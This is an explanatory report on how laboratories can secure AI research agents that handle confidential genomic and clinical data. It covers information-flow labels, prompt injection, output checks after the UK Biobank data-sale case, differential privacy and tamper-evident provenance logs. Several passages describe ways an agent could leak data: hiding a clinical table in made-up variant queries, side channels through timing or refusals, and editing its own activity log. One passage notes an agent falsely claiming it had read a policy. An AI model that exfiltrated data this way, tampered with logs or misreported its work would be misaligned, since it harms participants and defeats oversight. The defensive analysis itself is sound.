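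The team tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 tasks, such as managing email and finding related work, and ran each three times. Every run succeeded without human approval if the task's data were all trusted or all public. On tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data, as the invented study does with papers and exomes, the agent completed 21 of 27 runs when it could ask for approval and 6 of 27 when it couldn't. The approver was simulated and never made a mistake, so results could be worse with a tired researcher. But Flowsh asked for approval only 1.2 times per completed task, compared with 6.7 for a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. Tasks took 22% to 25% longer with Flowsh than in that sandbox.

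Flowsh's test policy has a gap that matters for patient data. It allowed a network request if either condition held, so an agent that had read only trusted data could send confidential records anywhere. The reasoning is that no attacker can have caused such a release, so the user presumably intended it. A sample policy for sending messages in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* has the same exception. But agents also disclose data by mistake, so a laboratory should require both conditions. Kim and colleagues describe this stricter setting and expect it to need more approvals.

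Girrens and Wang's SPA checks a complete plan before any of it runs. It cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but turning on the label checks reduced completed tasks from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate actions depend on what a tool returns.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with FlowSeal, which checks data only when the agent tries to write or share something. A separate model call compares the proposed output with the protected records. At most 3.3% of protected items leaked in any test, and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. However, FlowSeal assumes there is no prompt injection, so it isn't a substitute for the other systems.

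None of these teams tested a biomedical research workflow. Shim and colleagues came closest by testing a simulated personal assistant that holds someone's mental-health diagnosis. Microsoft has added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. A laboratory could try it but would have to write the labels and policies for its own tools.

### When the question itself is confidential

The annotation request in the table fails because the variants come from the exomes. A bare genomic position and a participant's full record have the same label, so a strict rule blocks both. The rule would also block a literature search for a gene on the agent's shortlist. A local copy of the reference data solves the problem for annotation. If the laboratory needs the outside service, it has three other options.

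The simplest option is a release rule, an exception that someone approves in advance. For example, the laboratory might let the service receive only the chromosome, position and changed DNA letter. These are generally enough for annotation, according to *SVAT*, which presents a method for secure annotation by an untrusted server.

A fixed program should take the variants directly from the filtered file, because an agent that writes its own requests could disguise other data as variants. Each of the genome's roughly 3.1 billion positions has three possible single-letter changes, so one made-up variant can encode log₂(9.3 billion), or about 33 bits. About 3,600 made-up variants could carry the study's 15-kilobyte clinical table to anyone who can read the service's log.

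A release rule adds almost no overhead, but it still lets real and possibly identifying variants reach the service. The laboratory must decide whether its data agreement permits this, which no technical test can determine. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled policies for relaxing labels among the field's unsolved problems.

The second option is to add decoy queries, which mix real variants with false ones. Decoys give surprisingly little protection against someone who already has a participant's genome. Suppose the laboratory adds nine realistic decoys for each real variant, so that the log resembles one from 1,500 people instead of 150. For a variant that 1 person in 100,000 carries, the probability of a chance match rises from about 0.15% to

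1 − (1 − 1/200,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5%.

One match is then about 67 times more likely if the person took part, down from 667 times, and two independent matches are still about 4,500 times more likely. For a chance match to have a 50% probability, the log would have to resemble one from about 69,000 people, which means 460 times the original traffic. The laboratory would also have to reuse the same decoys in each run, because otherwise the real variants could be identified as the ones that recur. *Scripps Genome ADVISER* describes an annotation server with its own privacy tool, but that tool protects data from interception on the way to the server, not from the server's operator, who is the concern here.

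The third option, private information retrieval, lets a user fetch a database entry without revealing which one. In a basic version, two servers hold the same database and the laboratory wants entry f:

1. The laboratory's program picks a random set of entries and asks the first server to combine them with XOR, an operation in which two copies of the same entry cancel out.
2. It sends the second server the same set with one change, adding f if it was absent or removing it if it was present.
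3. It combines the two answers. Every entry except f cancels out.

Each server receives a random set, so neither set reveals anything about f unless the servers combine them. *Private Information Retrieval for Large-Scale DNA-Based Data Storage* (2026) states this as I(Q; F) = 0, meaning that the query Q gives zero bits of information about the wanted entry F. Weaker versions allow up to ε bits.

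The privacy is excellent, but the method requires a lot of computation and data transfer. Each server must process about half the database for every query. If the database has 10 million entries, describing a random set takes 10 million bits, so 1,000 lookups would send 2.5 gigabytes to the two servers, and the laboratory could reasonably download the database instead. More elaborate schemes send much less. *Efficient and secure outsourcing of genomic data storage* reports a version for searching genetic variants that is slower than an ordinary search but fast enough for hospitals. Shimizu, Nuida and Rätsch (2016), in *Efficient privacy-preserving string search and an application in genomics*, instead use encryption that lets a server compute on a query it can't read. Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang (2026), in *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, reviewed 87 studies of privacy technology and found that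 cryptographic methods keep data confidential but require a lot of computation.

Private retrieval also requires the service's operator to support it. It makes most sense for a database that the operator won't let anyone download. For the invented study, a local copy is better than all three options, and a narrow release rule is the next best if the agreement allows it.

### What the agent's choices reveal

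Labels follow data into a tool call, but the call itself can also reveal information. Suppose an agent downloads a public treatment guideline only if a participant has a variant in a certain gene. The request contains no participant data, but anyone who sees it and knows the agent's plan learns that the participant has the variant. FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers the data sent but not the choice, order or timing of calls. Covering those too would mean blocking nearly every outside call after the agent had read anything confidential.

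Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks in CaMeL. If a program repeats a request once for each item in a confidential list, the number of requests reveals the length of the list. An error that occurs only for certain values reveals one bit each time, and a slow response can reveal which calculation ran. In the invented study, an agent that looked up candidate variants one participant at a time would reveal how many each participant has, even with private information retrieval. Tallam and Miller suggest batching requests, limiting repetitions and making operations take a fixed time. The laboratory could send all its lookups in one batch of fixed size.

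An agent's refusal can reveal sensitive data. Shim and colleagues had an attacker give an agent a shared page of true and false statements about someone's health and ask the agent to clean it up. The agent refused to delete the true statements, so the attacker learned which ones were true.

Tracking these indirect flows is possible but imprecise. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tracker that detected 37 of 40 cases where information affected only the agent's decisions. It also raised false alarms in all 14 cases where several sources merely covered the same topic. For most laboratories, indirect leaks are a smaller concern than an agent that sends whole records, because each leak reveals only a few bits, and only to an observer who knows what the agent was doing.

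### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels are a more ordinary danger. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the company's framework treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. If the laboratory forgot to label the tool that opens the exomes, the framework would let the agent send them anywhere. It is safer to treat unlabelled data as untrusted and confidential by default, so that forgetting a label causes inconvenience rather than a leak.

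Labels can also be wrong because each one covers a whole source. Flowsh's tests treated package repositories as trusted, although the malware in the PyPI incident came from one. Under the test policy, such malware could read exomes from a trusted file and send them out without triggering a check. A clinical table has a similar problem if the laboratory labels it trusted but someone at an outside clinic typed its comments.

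Overly cautious tracking applies labels to too much data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels are no longer useful. It proposes labels that record how much information an output contains about each source. Without a measure like this, the average age of the 150 participants has the same label as a single participant's exome, and a person must decide whether either may leave the laboratory.

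## Secure research environments and checks on outputs

Whether the average age of 150 participants may leave a laboratory depends on what the number would reveal, so labels can't settle the question. In a secure research environment, approved researchers analyse the data on a platform that the data's custodian controls. Results can leave only through a single exit, after an output check that addresses such questions. UK Biobank, the British health study, ran a platform without this check. In April 2026 it learned that people were offering its participants' data for sale.

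### From application to export

Many custodians plan their platforms around the Five Safes, a framework covering projects, people, data, settings and outputs. A typical study goes through these steps:

1. An institution describes its project, and a committee decides whether it is genuine research in the public interest.
2. The institution signs an agreement, and each researcher registers by name and completes training.
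3. The custodian removes direct identifiers and puts the approved data in a workspace for that project.
4. The researchers log in and run their analyses there, without downloading the data.
5. When they need a table or chart for a paper, they ask to export it, and the custodian checks that it reveals nothing about an individual.

The first four steps control who sees the data and where, and only the fifth checks what leaves the environment. Without that check, a researcher can save participants' records in a file, label it a result and take it out.

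### UK Biobank's platform

UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's report on the case in June. The study recruited 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010. When it opened its data to researchers in 2012, it let them download de-identified files to their own computers, as was usual then. Each institution agreed to keep the data secure and delete them when the project ended. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded data.

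UK Biobank began building a cloud platform in 2020, mainly because whole genomes are too large to download. Other data stayed downloadable until mid-2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the default and marked every file it supplied as non-downloadable. About 200 institutions have exemptions. The campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the list of exempt projects was not available to participants.

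The mark covered only the files that UK Biobank supplied. Researchers needed to export their results, so the platform let them download files they had made. Someone could open a table of participants, alter it slightly, save it under a new name and download it. The rules forbade this, but no software or person checked the file. Information-flow labels would have blocked the file, but they would also have blocked every legitimate result, so UK Biobank would still have needed to check which files to release.

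UK Biobank's policy on safe outputs consisted of reviewing researchers' publications. That review comes after the files have left, and it covers only what researchers choose to publish.

### Three listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff examined more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

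The first listing described tables covering all 500,000 participants, including their diagnosis codes. Staff posed as a potential buyer, received screenshots from the seller and traced them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's leader said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's credentials to export the data. The third listing was traced to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

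For the second listing, a screenshot of participants' code numbers matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the data set that the hospital obtained from the seller matched a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The committee had no clear explanation for the mismatch.

UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered participants' data on the platform and then exported it. This belief depends heavily on the hospitals' own accounts, which UK Biobank couldn't verify, and is least certain for the second listing. The project behind the first listing had also downloaded data in earlier years, so the platform wasn't the only possible source for that listing either.

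UK Biobank also believes that nobody bought the data. Alibaba removed the listings quickly, but a company working for UK Biobank easily obtained participants' records from one seller, and the Beijing project's leader obtained a data set from another. Both sellers could evidently supply data, so an earlier sale is hard to rule out.

The harm to participants is uncertain too. UK Biobank knows of no case in which a researcher or outsider identified a participant from its data without that participant's help. This is weak reassurance, since someone who had identified a participant would have little reason to announce it. The committee says hard evidence on the risk is lacking and recommends commissioning research on it.

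UK Biobank's monitoring of the internet missed the listings. The committee's independent risk expert thought UK Biobank might never have learned of them without the tip-off. The company that runs the platform watches for unusual downloads, but it flags them only after the file has left.

### Closure and reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request, stopped all running analyses and emailed 28,582 researchers. It told them to expect access again in early May. The committee then decided that the platform should stay closed until an output check was in place.

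UK Biobank already knew about the gap. It had agreed in 2025 that GP records would not go onto the platform without an output check. In February 2026, two months before the tip-off, it invited bids for automated checking software in *“Airlock” Output Checking System* (2026). The committee's report gives two completion dates for the system, early 2027 and April to June 2027. Checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

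A limit on export size is quicker to introduce, and PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* lists one among the new security measures, but a limit low enough to block a table of participant data would also block some legitimate results. At 100 bytes per person, a table of 500,000 participants takes up only 50 megabytes, while a legitimate genetic result with a 50-byte line for each of 10 million variants takes up 500 megabytes.

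Over the summer, the chief executive, Rory Collins, announced in *UKB-RAP* (2026) that access would return in phases. Researchers would be able to use the platform again from September but not export anything from it. Manual output checks with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027. This order makes sense because output checks aren't needed while exports are blocked.

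The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October Collins said that an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met security requirements, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). In mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to hear about a "staged reopening" on 16 December, so access may return soon.

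### Accidental exposures on GitHub

Researchers have also published UK Biobank data by mistake. Journals commonly require them to post their analysis code, and some have posted participants' records along with it, usually on GitHub. UK Biobank sent 80 legal notices about such exposures between July and December 2025. It is hard to tell from the number of notices how many people the files covered. Once a file is public, others can copy it before it is removed.

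Output checks on the platform can't protect data that was downloaded years ago. About 1,500 institutions received downloads under the old system, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted the data. For new projects, the platform itself provides most of the protection, because a researcher who has no copy of the data can't upload one by accident.

People, not AI agents, caused both the listings and the GitHub exposures, but the same gaps would be open to an agent. It could save participants' records among its results without any harmful intent, or log in to a researcher's account with a password someone gave it.

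### What an output check looks for

The simplest rule is a minimum cell count, which withholds any number in a table that describes too few people. If a table shows that one participant aged 80 or over has a certain diagnosis, anyone who knows an 80-year-old in the study learns something about them. UK Biobank advises researchers to suppress very small numbers, or to round counts to a multiple of at least five. It also tells them to leave suppressed counts out of the totals, because a reader could otherwise recover a missing 3 from a total of 23 and visible counts of 14 and 6.

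A minimum count fails when two tables overlap. Suppose the 150 participants in the invented study are on a platform that withholds counts below five. The agent produces a table, one participant withdraws from the study, and the agent repeats the analysis without them:

| | Participants | With a variant in the gene | With the variant and hearing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 150 | 23 | 9 |
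| Second table | 149 | 22 | 8 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every count in the two tables passes the check, but anyone who knows who withdrew can subtract one table from the other and learn that this person has both the variant and hearing loss. This is called differencing, and it requires only two tables from the same study, with no skill or access to the data.

Rounding gives only partial protection. To the nearest five, 9 and 8 both become 10, which hides the hearing loss. But 23 becomes 25 and 22 becomes 20, so a reader who knows that only one person left can work out that the true count fell from 23 to 22 and that this person had the variant.

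To prevent differencing, the checker has to compare each new table with everything the project has already exported. A person can do this for a paper with a few tables, particularly if the researcher explains how the groups differ. Researchers can avoid the problem more easily by fixing the list of participants once and using it for every table they plan to export.

Rare-disease research is also difficult because its most valuable finding may concern a single family. UK Biobank asks for at least 100 participants per cell on websites that let visitors browse summary statistics. A study of 150 people could publish almost nothing under that rule. Someone has to judge whether a particular variant can be published, rather than rely on a minimum count.

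### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces this case-by-case comparison with a mathematical guarantee, which it achieves by adding random noise to results. Let M be a procedure that takes a data set and produces a partly random output. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in whether they include one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

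P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Including or removing any one participant's data changes the probability of any output of M by a factor of at most exp(ε), so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 0.5, this factor is about 1.65. The guarantee holds no matter what else is known to whoever sees the output.

The usual method for a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough, or about 2.8 at ε = 0.5. In the example above, the platform might report 21.4 carriers in the first table and 24.0 in the second. The noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 4, which hides a true difference of 1.

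The noise reduces accuracy, most of all for small groups. An error of 2.8 is trivial in a count of 20,000 UK Biobank participants, but it is almost a third of the nine people with the variant and hearing loss. Ay and colleagues found the same pattern in their review. Differential privacy gave provable guarantees but reduced performance on unbalanced data, and noise impaired the detection of rare events most.

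Each additional result also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Suppose the custodian allows a total ε of 1 for the whole study and the agent requests 100 counts. Split equally, that gives each count an ε of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 141, nearly as large as the study itself. More refined accounting can reduce the noise severalfold in exchange for a slightly weaker guarantee, but it would still obscure a count of nine. For the invented study, a few carefully checked tables would be more useful than 100 noisy counts.

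### More files to check

An agent can rerun an analysis dozens of times in an afternoon, changing the age limit or the definition of the disease each time. If it exports every result, the checker receives many nearly identical tables, and differencing works by comparing such tables. A project with 20 tables has 190 pairs to compare, and one with 500 tables has 124,750. Combinations of three or more tables can also reveal a person.

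UK Biobank estimated that it would need more than 80 staff to check exports. The estimate was based on a platform used mostly by people writing their own analyses. If agents doubled the number of exports, the same approach would need more than 160.

Most of this checking is avoidable because nobody outside the platform needs the intermediate tables that the agent uses. The custodian could let the agent analyse data freely but allow only researchers to request exports, and limit how many files each project can export. The agent's logs should also stay inside the platform.

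Much of the remaining checking will have to be automated. UK Biobank plans to use AI to decide which exports are safe. Unlike an ordinary leak scanner, a data custodian holds the original records and can compare exports with them. UK Biobank's staff traced the Xianyu data this way. A sufficiently altered copy would be harder to match, and a language model used to check exports would itself be vulnerable to prompt injection.

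### Trained models as outputs

Researchers often want to export a trained model so that others can use it. A minimum cell count does not work as a check on these exports, because a model's weights are not counts of people. Some models contain their training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, compares each new patient with stored records of earlier patients, so exporting the model also exports those records.

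Neural networks store information less directly, but they can still memorise it. UK Biobank's committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce those data, and it wants a faster review of the risk. An agent makes the problem easier to miss because, when asked only to find which features predict a disease, it may train several models along the way and save them in the results folder.

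One solution is to keep the model on the platform and let outsiders send it a limited number of questions. Another is to train it with differential privacy, which restricts each participant's influence on the weights and adds noise during training. This has the same drawback as before, and a model meant to recognise a rare disease may lose the few examples that matter most. PHG Foundation argues that the new UK service for health data research should openly state the limits of what its secure environments can support, rather than just say that analysis takes place inside them. That seems right for models in particular, since the secure setting protects the training data only until the model leaves.

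### Calls to an outside model

If an agent on the platform uses a model hosted elsewhere, each prompt is in effect an export that skips the output check. Biomni typically took 6 to 24 steps per task. At one prompt per step, 100 tasks would produce 600 to 2,400 prompts, and no reviewer could read each one while the agent waited.

The custodian can run a model inside the platform, or extend the secure environment to a private model service under contract, as Boston Children's Hospital appears to have done. Otherwise it should refuse connections to outside models. UK Biobank promises in *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* that new controls will stop any data from leaving except through the airlock. Taken literally, that would rule out prompts to an outside model.

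The same page says that uploads from untrusted sources will face similar controls. Packages and papers can carry malware or hostile instructions, so a strict platform might closely resemble the redesigned version of the invented study, with a local model, fixed packages and no literature search during the analysis.

### Whose authorisation does an agent use?

Secure research environments grant access to approved people. UK Biobank, for example, checks each researcher's affiliation, requires training and holds the institution to its agreement. An AI agent can't sign an agreement or face professional consequences for breaking one, so it can act only under the authority of an approved researcher.

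As with the repository login, the platform can't distinguish an agent from the researcher whose account it uses. In two of the three Xianyu cases, an unregistered person used a registered colleague's account, which the platform also had no way to detect. Agents would also make alerts for unusual activity less effective, because suddenly opening thousands of files at 3 a.m. looks suspicious for a researcher but may be routine for an agent.

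The remedy is again to give the agent its own limited account, which here could run analyses but not request exports. The researcher would remain responsible for what the agent did. The logs would show whether the researcher or the agent took each action, which matters if the institution later has to explain an exposure. UK Biobank is now reviewing audit logs that go back to mid-2024, and it warns that they may be incomplete.

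Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank case to argue that oversight should continue after a custodian grants access, and that audit logs are of little use unless an institution is accountable for what they record. The argument is even stronger for agents. A committee can form some idea of how a person it approves will work, but an approved agent may behave quite differently after its developer updates the model.

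Official guidance on these environments is changing quickly. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026) records that, on the day the platform closed, a minister told the House of Commons that the government would soon issue new guidance on control of data from research studies. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, sets out expectations for how custodians give approved users access to genomic data. The department is also preparing guidelines for secure data environments, which UK Biobank's platform will have to meet. Until a custodian's rules mention agents, a laboratory should get written permission before running one on the platform, and should ask about the model the agent calls and the account it uses.

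## Recording what an agent did to the data

To trace the Xianyu listings, UK Biobank had to match sellers' screenshots to projects and rely on the hospitals' accounts of who had exported what. A laboratory whose agent leaks data will face the same questions, but it can answer them much faster if it has a provenance record, a structured account of which data, steps, people and software produced a result. The laboratory can use this record to trace a published finding back to its data, or to identify whose data the agent sent in an outside request.

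### The PROV model

Many provenance systems build on PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality and reliability.

In PROV, an entity is a piece of data or other thing, such as a variant file or a report. An activity is something that happens, such as one run of a script. An agent is any person or software responsible for an activity, so the term covers both the researcher and the research agent.

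Named relations connect them. Suppose a script reads a participant's variant file and writes a list of rare variants. The record then contains three statements:

- The script run "used" the variant file.
- The list "was generated by" the script run.
- The list "was attributed to" the research agent.

Each relation points from a later item to an earlier one or to whoever was responsible, so a reader can trace a report back to its sources by following the relations.

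### What PROV-AGENT adds

PROV has no specific categories for prompts or model calls. Agent software often logs these separately, so a prompt may be in one log and the file it led to in another. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) puts prompts, model calls and files in the same graph. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool run and model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and generates a response, and the record includes the model's name, provider and settings. The relation "was informed by" connects a tool run to the model calls it relied on. Prompts and responses are entities, as variant files are, so a search can trace a result back through a response and its prompt to earlier data.

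To capture all this, a programmer adds one line above the code for each tool, and the software then records the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. A wrapper around the model records prompts and responses. This takes little work, but it doesn't capture what happens inside a tool. For an agent like Biomni, which works by running code, the record might show only the code and its printed output, and omit which files the code opened and which servers it contacted.

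The evaluation was a preliminary demonstration in metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, not in biomedicine. In the planned system, sensors collect data as the printer lays down each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible next steps, and an agent running GPT-4o picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, so an error could spread through thousands of layers. The live link between the sensors and the simulation wasn't ready, so the team used a workflow that imitated the planned one. They showed how to trace a surprising decision back to its prompt and sensor data, and forward to the layers it affected. They did not report how complete the records were or how much recording slowed the work.

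Even a complete graph of this kind doesn't show whether the evidence supports the conclusion. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of agent provenance, points out that PROV has no direct way to express that one item supports or contradicts another, because this depends on comparing their contents. The graph can show that the agent read a paper before it named a gene, but not whether the paper supports that choice.

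### Recording a model's decision

A list of steps in order doesn't explain why the agent took each one. For example, if the filter script leaves 312 rare variants and the model chooses 12 of them to send to the outside annotation service, the list doesn't explain why it chose those 12. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) sets out what a record needs when a model's output decides what happens next.

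| What to record | In the invented study |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact release of the hosted model |
| Exact input | The full prompt, including the printed list of 312 variants |
| Settings | The temperature, which controls how random the output is |
| Decision rule | Annotate variants in genes linked to hearing loss first |
| Resulting action | A request containing 12 variants |

Alnasir also recommends recording how the workflow prepared the input and how confident the model was, if it gave a figure.

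The decision rule is the hardest item to record because it may not exist outside the model. If a script keeps every variant below a set frequency, the laboratory can save the exact threshold. If the model simply picks 12 variants, the laboratory has only the model's explanation, which may not be the real reason. In the Singapore test, for example, an agent claimed to have read a policy it had never opened. The record should therefore label the model's explanation as an explanation, not a rule.

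The laboratory also has to save the model's response, because it can't count on getting the same one again. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) notes that agents' outputs are not reproducible bit for bit. The company hosting the model may also have replaced the model by the time the laboratory repeats the request.

Alnasir criticizes PROV-AGENT because it is mainly for agents that work through prompts. A program that scores variants has no prompt, but its version and cut-off can determine which variants are kept, so the record needs to cover these decisions too.

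### Tracing a variant back to its source

Suppose the agent's report names one variant as the likely cause of the disease in two participants. A researcher who follows the graph backwards finds these steps:

1. The agent's final writing step generated the report, using a shortlist of variants.
2. A ranking step generated the shortlist, using the annotation service's response.
3. The annotation call generated that response, using a request with 12 variants.
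4. A model call chose the 12 variants from a list of 312.
5. The filter script generated the list, using 150 variant files.
6. The repository released the files, under an agreement that the record can name.

This is enough to check the method, but not to identify the two participants, because the filter script used all 150 files. Identifying them requires each row of the list to include the code numbers of the participants who have the variant. Later steps must keep those numbers attached to the row, but only inside the laboratory.

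*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) found that the link between a stored number and its source file is easily lost. The paper audited a notebook used by people and agents in a materials laboratory, not a biomedical one. In six studies that people had recorded by hand, the notebook generally showed which raw files belonged to which sample, but not which file each of the 26 stored numbers came from. The audit also turned up an implausible thickness of 319.4 metres for one coating. When the team re-read the files with the notebook's software, 13 of the stored numbers matched, 4 differed and 9 had no counterpart.

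The agents wrote the source file for every reported number in free text, but entered no results in the table where software could check them. Penkov and Shen redesigned the notebook to store, with each number, its source file, the version of the program that read the file, and any formula or manual selection used to produce the number. The software can then re-read the file and flag numbers that no longer match. In two further studies that agents recorded, every stored number was still linked to its source file and none had changed. This was a small test by the notebook's own developers, but the method would suit the variant list well.

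### Tracing an outside call forward

Suppose the annotation service announces that an intruder has copied its request log. The laboratory finds its call in the graph and looks up the 12 variants, whose rows carry the code numbers of four participants. It can then tell the repository that the call exposed four people. If the record linked only files, the laboratory would have to assume that all 150 were affected.

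Tracing what happened after the call may reveal further disclosures. The service's response went into the model's context, and the model then wrote a PubMed search that combined a gene with one participant's symptoms. It also saved a note in the agent's stored memory, where it could be read during a later project. The company hosting the model had already received far more data, because the prompt contained all 312 variants.

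The graph is less precise when a model writes the request itself. If the model adds "girl, 14, seizures" after reading five clinical rows, the graph connects the request to all five participants, and the laboratory has to read the exact text to tell which participant it describes. A script can also contact a server without the harness recording a separate call, so the laboratory should add the outbound proxy's log to the graph.

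### K-Dense BYOK's notebook and log

K-Dense BYOK is a free, open-source research assistant that runs on the researcher's own computer. BYOK stands for "bring your own keys", because the researcher supplies access to a model. The assistant can work in any field, and its developers' examples include oncology, immunology and the genetics of drug response.

The agent records hypotheses, methods, observations, decisions and notes in a Living Lab Notebook as it works. The notebook can link an observation to a hypothesis that it supports or refutes, a kind of link that PROV lacks. The agent corrects an entry by adding a new one, and the old one stays visible with a line through it.

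The application writes a separate log by watching the agent's tool calls, so the log doesn't depend on what the agent says it did. Each line records the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, the files the step read or wrote, and a hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if any character in the file changes. If the agent redraws a figure after fixing a bug, the application can flag notebook entries that cite the old version.

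A command can do almost anything, so the application compares the project folder before and after each one. It labels a link between a step and a file "observed" if the evidence is clear, "inferred" if a neighbouring step might have made the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's output.

The log works better for reproducing an analysis than for investigating a leak. It shortens tool inputs longer than 4 kilobytes, so it might not contain the full text of a long annotation request. It keeps up to 200 file links per step, enough for 150 exomes, and records how many it dropped. A step that read 500 files would lose 300 links. The log doesn't show what a command does internally, which could include contacting an outside service. It also omits software versions, random seeds and steps that run on remote computers.

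In July 2026 the developers compared K-Dense BYOK with two commercial platforms, Claude Science and Biomni Lab. Each platform attempted 20 research tasks once. Another model, Grok 4.5, scored the science and "research execution", the developers' term for how easily someone else could rerun, trace and audit the work.

| Platform | Scientific quality | Research execution |
|---|---|---|
| K-Dense BYOK | 86.0% | 64.5% |
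| Claude Science | 74.8% | 26.0% |
| Biomni Lab | 64.9% | 38.3% |

K-Dense BYOK and Claude Science both ran Claude Opus 4.8, so the software around the model probably explains much of the difference between them. But the judge scored only the files each platform delivered, and Claude Science may have kept records that it didn't export. The developers also ran the comparison themselves, and the judge could tell which platform had produced each set of files. The judge did not test K-Dense BYOK's log or notebook, so how much of an agent's activity the log captures remains untested.

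The log may also be open to tampering. The agent has no tool for writing to it, but the log is a plain text file in the project folder, and the agent's commands run with the researcher's permissions, so a command could presumably edit it.

### Hash chaining

A hash chain can reveal such an edit, because each entry's hash covers both the new record and the previous hash:

Hᵢ = h(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, Hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, ‖ means joining the two, and h is a hash function such as SHA-256.

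A toy hash function illustrates the method. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the number in the new record, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous hash is 0.

| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 says "2 variants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened 150 variant files | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | Sent 12 variants to the annotation service | 562 | 552 |
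| 3 | Saved 1 report | 795 | 425 |

Suppose someone changes the 12 to a 2 to make the disclosure look smaller. A checker recomputes the second hash and gets 552, but the logged hash is 562. If the same person has also changed the logged hash to 552, the check fails at entry 3, where the logged hash is 795 but the recomputed one is 425.

The toy function is easy to cheat, since a record of 1,012 variants would also give 562. SHA-256 produces a 256-bit code, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two records with the same code.

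### What a chain cannot show

Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash. If the editor changes the hash 795 to 425, all three entries pass the check. The laboratory can detect the edit only if it has stored a hash somewhere the editor can't reach. If it sent 795 to the data repository at the end of the run, comparing that copy with the new 425 would reveal the edit.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing hashes of important agent records on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. This proves that a record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since. A laboratory could do the same more simply by emailing the hash to the repository, which only has to keep a short code and a date. Records are protected only once their hash arrives, so if a laboratory sends one each evening, that day's entries can be rewritten until then.

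A hash-chained log still passes its integrity check after its most recent entries are deleted, as the documentation for *arcaeon ledger*, a small logging tool, warns. If the last of three entries is deleted, for example, the first two still pass. A hash stored outside the log after the third entry was written would reveal the deletion. Hashes cannot reveal that an entry was false when it was written, and the same documentation warns that a chained record may contain something a model made up.

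Unrecorded actions are a bigger problem for tracing leaks than altered records. A hash chain can protect log entries, but it can't ensure that every action has one. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* defines a stricter standard, in which an organisation first decides which kinds of action it must account for. Every such action then needs an entry that records which agent took it, its inputs and outputs, and its place in the sequence, in a form that nobody can later deny or alter undetected.

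To track disclosure, the laboratory could record every request that leaves the sandbox. The outbound proxy would log each request before forwarding it, and refuse to forward it if logging failed. If the proxy is the only way out, no request can leave unrecorded. The log would still not include connections that start on the model provider's own computers.

### The log as a new store of sensitive data

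A record detailed enough to investigate a leak contains much of the data that could leak. LangChain's *agentsystems notary* describes a tool that saves the full text of every prompt and response in the user's own storage and sends only hashes to a separate store. Whoever keeps the hashes learns little from them, but the user now has a second copy of everything the model received.

Anyone who obtains a log of an agent's prompts can read the data in them without needing the original files. The log can hold many copies of the same data, because the harness resends the accumulated text at each step. If a script prints a clinical table at step 3 of a 24-step run, the table appears in the prompts for steps 4 to 24, so the log holds 21 copies.

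Alnasir argues that rules on access, retention and transfer should cover such derived data as well as the original files. For the invented study, the log should have the same access limits as the exomes and a deletion date. The laboratory can also save a pointer to each data file instead of another copy, as PROV-AGENT typically does. Prompts are harder to shorten because the record of a decision includes the exact input.

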